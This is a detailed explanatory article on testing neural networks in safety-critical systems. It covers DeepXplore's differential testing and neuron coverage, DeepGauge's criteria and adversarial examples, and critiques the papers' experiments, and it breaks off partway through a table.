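# Software testing of neural networks in safety-critical systems: DeepXplore, DeepGauge, TensorFuzz and the work that followed

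## Why can neural networks not be tested like ordinary programs?

Software testing of neural networks means running a trained network on chosen inputs to find the ones it gets wrong. Its methods come from the testing of ordinary programs. It matters most where a wrong answer can injure someone, as in networks that steer cars, read medical scans or warn aircraft of a collision.

Neural network testing is a young field. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on the field's largest branch, the earliest from 2017. That year, *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a measure of how much of a network a set of inputs exercises, and searched for inputs on which similar networks disagree. In March 2018, *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) added five finer measures of the same general kind. In July 2018, *TensorFuzz*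 (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted to neural networks the technique of fuzzing, which mutates inputs at random and keeps the ones that cause new behaviour.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's output for that input, called its activation. A very common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero.

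*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening et al., 2018) includes a toy network small enough to work by hand. Its input is a pair of numbers, and its first hidden layer has three neurons with the weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). For the input (0, 1), the three sums are 1, −2 and 1. Negative sums are set to 0, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the middle neuron has no effect on later layers. For the input (1, 0), the activations are 4, 0 and 0. The network does the same arithmetic for both inputs, and only the pattern of activations changes.

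Developers collect a training set of examples paired with the right answers, called labels. A training procedure then adjusts the network's weights a little at a time until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers keep a separate test set out of training, and the network's accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes this as a reversal of how people usually build software, because training infers the rules from data instead of a programmer writing them down. As a result, the critical behaviour often has neither a complete specification nor source code that a tester could read.

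### What testers of ordinary programs measure

A tester of an ordinary program runs it on a set of inputs, called a test suite, and compares each output with the expected one. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. It may be a written specification, an answer worked out beforehand, or an older program that does the same job.

No test suite can contain every possible input, so testers also want to know how thorough theirs is. A coverage criterion lists the parts of the program that a suite must exercise. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the suite ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of branches it took, counting both sides of every "if".

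Pei and colleagues illustrate the value of code coverage with a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number, 0xdeadbeef in hexadecimal. A random 32-bit input matches that number about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a coverage report shows that the line handling this case has never run, and a tester can read the code to work out which input reaches it. This works only if the programmer wrote a separate line for the special case.

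Some industry standards require test coverage. Ma and colleagues cite the space-software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage at two of its criticality levels. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), used for aircraft software, is stricter because tests must show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome on its own.

### Ten inputs and every line of code

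A neural network has no separate line of code for a special case. The same code runs through the layers, multiplying and adding, whether the photograph shows a face or a car. The information that distinguishes the two is in the weights.

Pei and colleagues measured how poorly code coverage works for neural networks. They ran each of fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, on ten inputs picked at random from its test set. They then counted the lines of Python code that had run and calculated neuron coverage, the share of all neurons whose activation had exceeded a threshold for at least one of the ten inputs.

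| Task (dataset) | Neurons per network | Line coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 52 to 268 | 100% | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888 to 94,059 | 100% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Steering from a car's camera (Udacity) | 844 to 1,560 | 100% | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files (Contagio/VirusTotal) | 402 to 802 | 100% | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Malicious Android apps (Drebin) | 102 to 402 | 100% | 10% to 28.6% |

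Ten inputs ran every line of code for all fifteen networks, but neuron coverage never passed 34%. For most of the networks, a single input ran every line.

Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. Their experiment supports only the criticism of code coverage. Line coverage is useless here because it reaches its maximum after ten inputs, so it cannot distinguish a careless test suite from a careful one. But neuron coverage starting low does not make it a good guide to faults. The low figures are also partly due to how the researchers counted neurons. They rescaled activations in each layer from 0 for the least active neuron to 1 for the most active, and counted a neuron only if it exceeded 0.75. In a layer with thousands of neurons, few will. Neuron coverage can also reach 100%, as it did with the complete test set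 of PDF files.

Each ReLU neuron in a network is either on or off, which gives the network branches, but there are too many combinations of them to test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes among its benchmarks small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 neurons each. Such a network has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on/off combinations. Many of these may be impossible to reach, but no test suite will cover the rest.

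### Which inputs, and who decides that an output is wrong?

Without a useful count of lines or branches, the tester needs another way to choose which inputs to try next and, ideally, to decide when to stop. There are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits above. Nearly all of them are noise, and nothing marks the ones worth testing.

The other difficulty is recognising a wrong output. Bugs in ordinary programs often cause crashes, but a neural network returns a list of scores for any input, even random noise, and nothing in the list shows that it is wrong. Testers call this the oracle problem, which *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2026) defines as the absence or unreliability of a mechanism that supplies the expected behaviour.

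For images, the natural oracle is a person. Huang and colleagues define an error as a legitimate input on which the network and a human give different answers. Someone must therefore be paid to label every new test input, and in some fields people are not good at it. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional has trouble judging whether a program is malicious without running it. Labels can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) makes the more general point that every test run relies on the oracle but no test checks it, so its faults go unnoticed.

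Testers can replace the person who checks the output with a second network, or with a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. Both substitutes save labour, but they can be wrong. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists the size of the input domain, the oracle problem and the lack of a reliable criterion for ending the tests among the major limits of traditional software testing when applied to machine learning.

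### Why accuracy says little about rare inputs

Accuracy on a test set is still the usual measure of a network's quality, and it avoids the oracle problem because test sets come with labels. Its weakness is that developers commonly split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so whatever is rare in the collection is rare in both.

Suppose one road image in 100,000 shows a certain hazard. A random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. If the set does contain one, and the network fails on it, accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, which a developer would not notice. But a car driving through thousands of scenes a day would encounter the hazard before long.

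Accuracy also depends on the collection resembling the data the network will meet in use, and Ben Braiek and Khomh say this assumption often cannot be met in practice. For example, the verification competition includes a network trained to read German traffic signs. It read 96.5% of the German test images correctly, but 88.2% of the Belgian ones and 81.5% of the Chinese ones. Its developers had removed every type of sign from the Belgian and Chinese sets that the German set lacked, so unfamiliar categories cannot explain the drop.

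### Adversarial examples

Other failures hardly ever turn up in collected data and are nonetheless easy to produce. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually with the help of gradients, so that the model errs. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change in brightness would increase the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the error:

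x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training reduces. Each shift has little effect alone, but the effects all add up in the same direction. In a neuron with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels.

With ε set to 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a person can still easily read the altered handwritten digits, but one type of network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of that type misread about 1% of the unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they look convincing on naturally occurring data but are exposed as fakes on other inputs.

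Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would work. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a slower version that takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back whenever it exceeds the permitted distance from the original.

These attacks address both difficulties for inputs close to a labelled one. They use the gradient to find the new input and keep the original label as the oracle, assuming that a barely visible change cannot alter the right answer. That assumption limits the attacks to barely visible changes, and Pei and colleagues object that a person would again have to check anything larger.

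### Testing and proof

A failed attack does not show that a network is safe from attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely do better, though they granted that isolated points with higher error might exist. Their most resistant network for small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) kept an accuracy of 46% under the strongest attacks they tried. Since a stronger attack could only lower this figure, 46% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the worst possible attack.

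A formal verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, for instance that every image within distance ε of a certain photograph receives the same label. It then searches for a proof that the property holds throughout the region, or for a counterexample. A proof rules out violations of the property within that region, which testing a sample of inputs cannot do.

Verification techniques scale much better than they did in 2017, when Pei and colleagues wrote that none scaled well to real-world networks. In the 2026 competition, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The competition's networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

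But the regions are often tiny. In one set of image problems, each pixel may change by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Proofs also still take a lot of computation. One CIFAR-10 network, trained specifically to be provably robust, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. At a distance of 2/255, the same tool could prove it both correct and robust for 66.0% of the images, and timed out after 1,000 seconds on 6.6%. Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample.

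A proof about inputs close to an image of one German road sign does not cover Chinese signs. Testing gives no such guarantee, but it needs far less computation, so it can work on larger networks. It can also change an input by any amount, as long as some oracle still applies to the result.

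## How does DeepXplore find errors without labelled data?

DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until one of them disagrees with the others. If one network classifies a photograph as a car and another classifies it as a face, at least one of them is wrong, and this is clear without a label for the photograph. Software engineers call this differential testing and had long used it on programs with several independent versions, such as C compilers and PDF viewers. They run the same input through all the versions and investigate any difference. Pei and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars from different companies could be used to check one another in the same way.

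DeepXplore uses gradients to search for inputs on which networks disagree, because accurate networks agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and a test set would reveal few disagreements. It also tries to make each new input activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, so that the search does not keep finding slightly different forms of the same error.

### Neuron coverage

Let N be the set of all neurons in a network, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is then

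NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Pei and colleagues wrote "for all x" in their coverage formula where they meant "for at least one x". Read literally, the formula would count only the neurons that every test input activates, so adding tests could never raise coverage and would often lower it. Their text and experiments use "at least one", as does the definition in *TensorFuzz*.

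DeepXplore illustrates neuron coverage with a network of eight neurons that distinguishes cars from faces. With an activation threshold of 0, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. A second picture raises coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three.

DeepXplore counts the neurons its tests activate because neurons tend to respond to particular features. In an image classifier, those in early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to things like noses and wheels, though Pei and colleagues grant that not every neuron has such a clear meaning. On this view, if no test activates a neuron, the tests have missed one of the network's rules.

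As evidence, DeepXplore compared the neurons activated by pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 neurons, where each image activated about 84. Pairs showing the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, while pairs showing different digits had 45.9. So the activations reflect which digit an image shows, but a tester already knows to include all ten digits. The experiment does not show that, among images of the same digit, the ones that activate new neurons are more likely to be misclassified.

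Another of their examples shows a gap in neuron coverage. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together, which hardly ever happens with ordinary test images. Neuron coverage would not reveal that this combination is missing, because it ignores whether neurons were active at the same time. A normal face activates "nose" and a red car activates "red", so those two pictures are enough to cover both neurons.

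### The search, step by step

DeepXplore needs at least two trained networks, access to their weights, and a collection of unlabelled inputs to use as seeds. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a seed x that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network at random, F_j. The search will try to change this network's answer and leave the others' answers alone.
3. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
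4. Calculate the gradient of the objective below with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel or feature.
5. Adjust the gradient so that the change is a permitted one, and move the input a step of size s in that direction.
6. If F_j now disagrees with the other networks, save the input as a test, record which neurons it activated, and go on to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.
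7. Stop once the saved tests reach the neuron coverage that the tester asked for. Until then, keep cycling through the seeds.

The objective that the search tries to increase is

obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron. The first term rewards inputs for which the other networks still assign a high probability to c, their original prediction. The second rewards inputs for which F_j assigns a low probability to c, and the third rewards activating the chosen neuron.

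Suppose three networks each give a seed a 0.9 probability of being a car, and λ₁ is 1. Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker version of the picture gets only 0.2 from the chosen network but 0.8 from each of the other two, the objective rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the chosen network has probably changed its answer.

DeepXplore's calculation is much like training, except that it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It is also much faster. Pei and colleagues reported that computing a prediction and a gradient for a large image classifier took about 120 milliseconds per image, while training one such network could take seven days on the same graphics card.

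The tester has to set λ₁, λ₂, the step size s and the threshold t. Among the values the researchers tried, the fastest λ₁ and s differed across the five tasks, but a λ₂ of 0.5 was the fastest for all of them. With a step size of 0.01, the search found its first disagreement on handwritten digits in 0.19 seconds, faster than with any larger step. On ImageNet photographs, the same step size took 9.3 seconds, compared with 1.06 seconds for a step size of 10.

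### Keeping the altered input realistic

Following the gradient freely would change every pixel by a different amount and produce images that no camera would take. DeepXplore therefore modifies the gradient at each step to fit a constraint. Pei and colleagues used three for images:

- **Lighting:** every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient determines which.
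- **A single rectangle:** only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, as if something were blocking part of the lens. The search can place the rectangle anywhere.
- **Several tiny black patches:** pixels in small squares may only get darker, to imitate dirt on the lens.

Testing the malware detectors required different rules, because changing a malicious file at random could stop it from working. For Android apps, DeepXplore may not change the code and may only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. It may not remove entries, since an app without a permission it needs might lose some functions. In one case, the added entries included a permission to make phone calls, and the classifier then marked a malicious app as harmless. For PDF files, DeepXplore followed limits that earlier researchers had worked out for each feature.

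The lighting constraint makes the image searches much narrower than the general algorithm suggests, and apart from some illustrations, it was the only constraint in the image experiments. If all pixels must change by the same amount, the gradient determines only whether to brighten or darken the image. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, there are at most 255 steps in either direction, so a tester could try them all. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, describe a later tool, VeriVis, which checks an image exhaustively under certain transformations. Unlike DeepXplore, it can therefore establish that none of them changes the network's answer for that image.

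### Fifteen networks, 2,000 seeds each

Pei and colleagues searched for disagreements among the fifteen networks they had used to compare neuron coverage with code coverage, starting from 2,000 seeds per network. They also measured the time and number of seeds DeepXplore needed to reach 100% neuron coverage on a laptop with a graphics card.

| Task | Disagreements found, by network | Time to full coverage | Seeds for full coverage |
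|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 6.6 to 7.6 s | 9 |
| Photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 42.7 to 45.3 s | 35 |
| Steering | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 9.8 to 12.3 s | 12 |
| Malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 23.2 to 31.1 s | 6 |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 152.9 to 196.4 s | 16 |

"Full coverage" leaves out the fully connected layers of the networks for digits, photographs and steering, because some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate.

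The three steering networks are versions of DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that takes an image from a car's front camera and outputs a steering angle. The first copies the original design. The second removes a layer that normalises the data and sets the initial weights differently. The third has fewer layers and adds dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. All three were trained on the same public dataset, which the online education company Udacity released for a competition. It contains 101,396 training images and 5,614 test images, each paired with the human driver's steering angle.

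The reported accuracies of 99.91% to 99.96% are one minus the mean squared error of the steering angle, not shares of correct answers, so they come out close to 100% whenever the errors are numerically small. The networks did imitate the human driver closely on the test images, but for 92% of the seed images, DeepXplore made them disagree by changing only the brightness.

In the best-known example, a DAVE-2 network steers left on one road image and right, towards a guard rail, on a slightly darker version. Pei and colleagues describe this as the car crashing into the guard rail, but they ran the networks on single recorded images, without a real or simulated car. A wrong angle for one frame might cause a crash, or the network might correct it in the next frame.

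They also call all the inputs in the table erroneous behaviours, although they counted disagreements between networks. The distinction matters little for handwritten digits, since a clear digit has one right answer. It matters more for steering. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* itself points out that a car can drive safely at many slightly different angles, so two networks can disagree and both be acceptable. The original DeepXplore paper does not give the difference in angle that counted as a disagreement, which makes the three steering figures hard to interpret.

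### What the coverage goal adds to the search

With the same number of inputs, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. This is expected, because DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and the other two methods do not. The higher coverage is an advantage only if it leads to finding more errors, or more varied ones.

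Pei and colleagues tested the second possibility on handwritten digits. They ran DeepXplore from 2,000 seeds with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and then on (λ₂ = 1), and repeated this three times. They measured the diversity of the resulting inputs by adding up the changes in all the pixels between each new image and its seed, then averaging the totals.

| Run | Disagreements, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on | "Diversity", off → on |
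|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 → 658 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Turning on the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% and raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues emphasise the rise in diversity and argue that a raw count of disagreements is a poor measure, because tiny changes to a single failing image can produce any number of them.

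That objection to the count is fair, but DeepXplore's measure of diversity does not solve the problem, because it compares each new image only with its seed and not with the other new images. A hundred images that had all changed in the same way would score as highly diverse if the change was large. Under the lighting constraint, the images could only have changed in brightness. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, the averages in the first run correspond to a shift of about 0.30 per pixel without the coverage term and 0.36 with it. The experiment may therefore show only that the coverage term led to brighter or darker pictures.

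The scores also vary a lot between runs. The third run with the coverage term scored 182.7, lower than the first two runs without it. The researchers did not group the failures by cause, which they would have needed to do to show that the coverage term finds more kinds of error.

The coverage term also slowed the search. Raising its weight, λ₂, from 0.5 to 3 increased the time to the first disagreement for all five tasks, for example from 0.56 to 0.74 seconds for steering and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDF files. A slower search could be worthwhile if it found more varied errors, but the evidence does not establish whether it does.

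Coverage works even less well as a rule for when to stop testing. For the steering networks, DeepXplore reached full coverage of the layers it counted after 12 seeds and about 10 seconds. A tester who stopped there would have had only a handful of failing images, while the longer run, from 2,000 seeds per network, found more than 1,700 disagreements for each. Many of these may have the same cause, but the tester cannot use the coverage score to check, because it is already at its maximum. Later studies examined directly whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults.

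### How the threshold changes the score

The score depends heavily on the threshold t. The toy network described earlier has three neurons in its first hidden layer, with activations of 1, 0 and 1 for one input and 4, 0 and 0 for another. Together, the two inputs cover two of the three neurons when t is 0, one when t is 2, and none when t is 5.

Published results for real networks differ just as much. Pei and colleagues reported that the complete MNIST test set, 10,000 images of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three networks. A few months later, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, reported almost 100% coverage from 25 images of the same test set on each of ten networks they had trained. None of the 25 images was an adversarial example. Sun and colleagues concluded that high neuron coverage is too easy to reach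 to justify confidence in a safety-critical network.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 after rescaling the activations in each layer, so a neuron had to be among the most active in its layer. Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0, so any positive activation was enough. They also used a different type of network, in which every neuron is connected to the whole layer before it, and they replaced black pixels in the images with random values of up to 0.1 to raise coverage. *TensorFuzz* describes their finding as a result about 25 randomly selected images, without mentioning that the images had been altered.

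The experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that, with a threshold of 0, a small and unremarkable set of images can get a nearly perfect coverage score. It does not show that 25 unaltered images would cover the networks in the DeepXplore paper. Pei and colleagues also used a threshold of 0 in their main search for disagreements, but they used 0.25 in the diversity experiment and 0.75 in the comparison with code coverage.

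A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but not more meaningful. A ReLU neuron begins to affect later layers when its output rises above 0, but nothing comparable happens at 0.75. Other kinds of neuron have no such natural dividing line. A sigmoid neuron, for example, always outputs a value between 0 and 1, so any single input covers it at a threshold of 0.

Rescaling gives the most active neuron in a layer a value of 1, however weak its activation, so every input covers at least one neuron per layer. Whether a neuron counts as covered also depends on the activations of the other neurons in its layer. A reported neuron coverage of 90% therefore means little without the threshold, the rescaling method and the layers measured.

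### Letting the majority supply the labels

When three or more networks disagree on an image, a majority vote can supply the missing label. Pei and colleagues proposed using these labels to repair the networks. They started with three digit classifiers trained on 60,000 images, added 100 of the failing images DeepXplore had generated to the training set, and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images.

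This is an encouraging result for only 100 images, but the size of the gain is puzzling. The digit classifiers listed in the paper already classified between 98.3% and 99.0% of the test images correctly, so they could gain at most 1.7 percentage points on those images. A lead of 3 points would mean the other methods had made the networks worse, or the researchers had started from less accurate networks or used different test images. They do not explain which. They also did not repeat the experiment with the steering networks, where a repair would matter more.

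DeepXplore also used disagreements between networks to find corrupted training data. The researchers trained one digit classifier on the normal training set and another on a copy in which they had labelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, the researchers identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones.

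The experiment was an easy case. It relied on a second network trained on clean data, and anyone who has a clean copy of the labels can find the corrupted ones by comparing the two sets. The researchers also knew which digits to look at. They do not report how many correctly labelled 9s the method flagged by mistake, so readers can tell little from the 95.6% detection rate about how useful the method would be. A more realistic test would use two datasets from different sources, with neither known to be clean.

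### Errors that differential testing misses

If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore finds no disagreement and misses the error. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

The three steering networks in DeepXplore were not independent in that sense, because they were variations on one design and learned from the same recordings. If those recordings contained no snow, none of the networks would have learned to steer on a snow-covered road, and they might well all fail there. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported in 2014 that even networks trained on separate data can share errors. Adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others, and the networks often gave the same wrong answer.

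A majority can also be wrong. Suppose three networks answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a file is malicious, and each errs with probability p, independently of the others. They disagree when one is wrong, with probability 3p(1 − p)², or when two are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p). Given that they disagree, the probability that the majority is wrong is therefore p. This hardly matters if the networks err on 1% of files, but DeepXplore searches for inputs on which the networks are close to changing their answers. If each network errs on 40% of those, the vote gives the wrong label to 40% of the disagreements, and retraining on them would train the correct network to make the others' mistake.

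The vote is also not fully independent of the search, because the objective rewards inputs on which the other networks keep their original answer. In most cases the vote will therefore return the class that the networks agreed on at the start. DeepXplore's oracle is thus similar to the one behind adversarial examples, which assumes that the change has not altered the right answer. The other networks do add some protection, because if darkening a picture removed everything that identifies a car, their confidence would probably fall too, and the search would gain little from the change.

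The networks' shared answer on a seed input can also be wrong, because DeepXplore checks that they agree but cannot check that they are right. If all three networks read a badly written 4 as a 9, and brightening the image leads one of them to read it correctly, that network appears to be the one that failed.

Differential testing works best with networks that are accurate but different from each other, and a tester may not have such networks. Pei and colleagues used variants of a small digit classifier to measure how different they need to be. When the networks' training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when the training sets differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. When one network had an extra filter per layer, a small change to the design, it needed 70.

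The DeepXplore paper presents this as a sign that the tool can detect even very small differences. It also means that the number of disagreements depends on how much the networks differ, as well as how often they are wrong. Two copies of the same bad network would produce no disagreements, but a good network tested alongside a bad one would produce many.

DeepXplore would be hard to use to compare networks from competing car companies, because its search needs the gradient of every network, and therefore its weights, which companies have little reason to give a competitor. A developer can instead train several versions in-house, but those are likely to share data and design choices, and so to make some of the same errors.

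DeepXplore's reliance on gradients also limits which changes it can try. In a shorter version of the paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2019, Pei and colleagues note that gradients are difficult to calculate for effects such as rain or snow. DeepTest, a tool that some of them built for self-driving cars, avoids this problem by trying combinations of transformations and keeping those that increase neuron coverage.

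## What do the DeepGauge criteria measure that neuron coverage does not?

Neuron coverage records only whether any test pushed a neuron's activation above a threshold. DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues, measures how much of the neuron's activation range seen in training the tests covered, and whether any test pushed the activation outside that range. Three of its five criteria make these measurements for each neuron separately, and the other two record which neurons are most active in each layer.

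### The trouble with a single threshold

Ma and colleagues objected to using the same threshold for every neuron because typical activations differ widely between neurons. Suppose one neuron always outputs between 0.01 and 0.05, and another always outputs between 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, no test can cover the first neuron and every test covers the second, so neither neuron helps a tester distinguish a thorough test suite from a poor one.

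DeepXplore's rescaling does not solve this, because it treats each input separately. A rescaled activation of 0.3 can mean a weak response to one image and a strong response to another. Rescaling also hides whether an image activates a layer barely or far more than usual, which a tester looking for unusual inputs would want to know.

Ma and colleagues also measured neuron coverage with thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, first on ordinary test images and then on the same images plus adversarial examples. The scores were almost identical, which they saw as a failure because neuron coverage could not distinguish images that a network classifies correctly from adversarial images that it misclassifies. They judged their own criteria by the same standard and expected a good criterion's score to rise when adversarial examples are added to the test suite.

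### Each neuron's range in training

To use DeepGauge, a tester first runs the training set through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n, written low_n and high_n. Ma and colleagues call the interval between them the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Inputs that resemble the training data should rarely push a neuron's activation outside this interval. Faults can occur in either region, so a thorough test suite should cover both.

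K-multisection neuron coverage applies to the major function region. It divides each neuron's range into k sections of equal width and counts the sections that the tests reach. With N as the set of neurons and T as the set of test inputs, as before, the formula is

KMNCov(T, k) = Σ_{n ∈ N} (number of sections of n that at least one x ∈ T reaches) / (k · |N|)

Neuron boundary coverage applies to the corner-case regions. Let Upper(T) be the set of neurons that at least one test pushes above high_n, and Lower(T) the set that at least one test pushes below low_n. Each neuron has one corner-case region on either side of its range, so

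NBCov(T) = (|Upper(T)| + |Lower(T)|) / (2 · |N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the neurons that a test set pushes above their highest output recorded in training. Ma and colleagues measured these separately because some earlier research had suggested that unusually active neurons reveal useful patterns in what a network has learned.

SNACov(T) = |Upper(T)| / |N|

Suppose a neuron's activations on the training data ranged from 0 to 1, and this range is divided into four equal sections. Four test inputs produce activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.35 and 1.2. The first falls in the lowest section, the next two fall in the second section, and the last is above the range. The tests have reached two of the four sections, so k-multisection coverage is 2/4. They have reached the upper corner-case region but not the lower one, so boundary coverage is 1/2 and strong activation coverage is 1.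 With a threshold of 0, the first input alone would have brought neuron coverage to its maximum.

If a ReLU neuron's lowest output in training is 0, no test can reach its lower region, because ReLU never outputs less than 0. The neuron's boundary coverage therefore cannot exceed 1/2. Ma and colleagues suggest that ReLU is why the lower regions were harder to reach in most of their experiments.

A neuron's lowest and highest activations only roughly describe its behavior in training. Ma and colleagues used them because working out each neuron's full distribution would take too much computation. One odd training image can widen a neuron's range, and the added values then count as part of its major function region. If a neuron's training activations were all close to 0 or close to 1, the region also includes the values in between, which never occurred in training.

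### The most active neurons in each layer

The two remaining criteria compare neurons within a layer. Let top_k(x, i) be the k neurons with the highest activations in layer i for input x. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of all neurons that have been among the top k in their layer for at least one test:

TKNCov(T, k) = |⋃_{x ∈ T} ⋃_{i} top_k(x, i)| / |N|

The number of top-k neuron patterns also takes into account which neurons were at the top together. A pattern lists the top k neurons of every layer, from the first to the last layer l, for one input:

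TKNPat(T, k) = |{(top_k(x, 1), …, top_k(x, l)) : x ∈ T}|

For example, suppose a network has a single layer with neurons A, B and C, and three inputs give them activations of (5, 2, 1), (4, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 6). With k = 1, the most active neuron is A for the first two inputs and C for the third, so top-1 coverage is 2/3 and there are two patterns. With k = 2, the most active neurons are A and B for the first two inputs and B and C for the third. All three neurons have been in the top two, so top-2 coverage is 1, but there are still two patterns.

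Patterns could reveal some of the combinations that neuron coverage misses. In Pei and colleagues' clown example, if the neurons for "nose" and "red" are in the same layer and the clown makes them the two most active, the result is a top-2 pattern that faces and red cars do not produce. The three criteria based on ranges would miss the combination if each neuron stayed within values that other tests had already produced. The pattern count is not a percentage, and a tester cannot tell from it how many patterns are missing.

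Guo and colleagues mention a later tool, FalsifyAI, that extends top-k coverage to a network's consecutive runs in cyber-physical systems, where software controls a machine.

### Adding adversarial examples to the test set

Ma and colleagues tried the criteria on five networks. LeNet-1 (52 neurons), LeNet-4 (148 neurons) and LeNet-5 (268 neurons) are small classifiers of handwritten digits. VGG-19 (16,168 neurons) and ResNet-50 (94,059 neurons) classify ImageNet photographs.

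DeepGauge measured coverage on ordinary test images and then added adversarial examples from one attack at a time. It used FGSM and three other attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, much like PGD. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) raises the score of a chosen wrong class while lowering the scores of the others. The Carlini/Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

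Adding the images from any one attack doubled the original suite, from 10,000 to 20,000 images for digits and from 5,000 to 10,000 for photographs. JSMA did not run successfully on the two large networks.

The researchers tried two or three settings of each criterion, 14 in all. They scored 23 combinations of a network and a test suite under each setting, which they count as 322 experimental configurations. The table shows one attack on each of two networks.

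| Criterion | LeNet-4, test images | With JSMA added | ResNet-50, test images | With BIM added |
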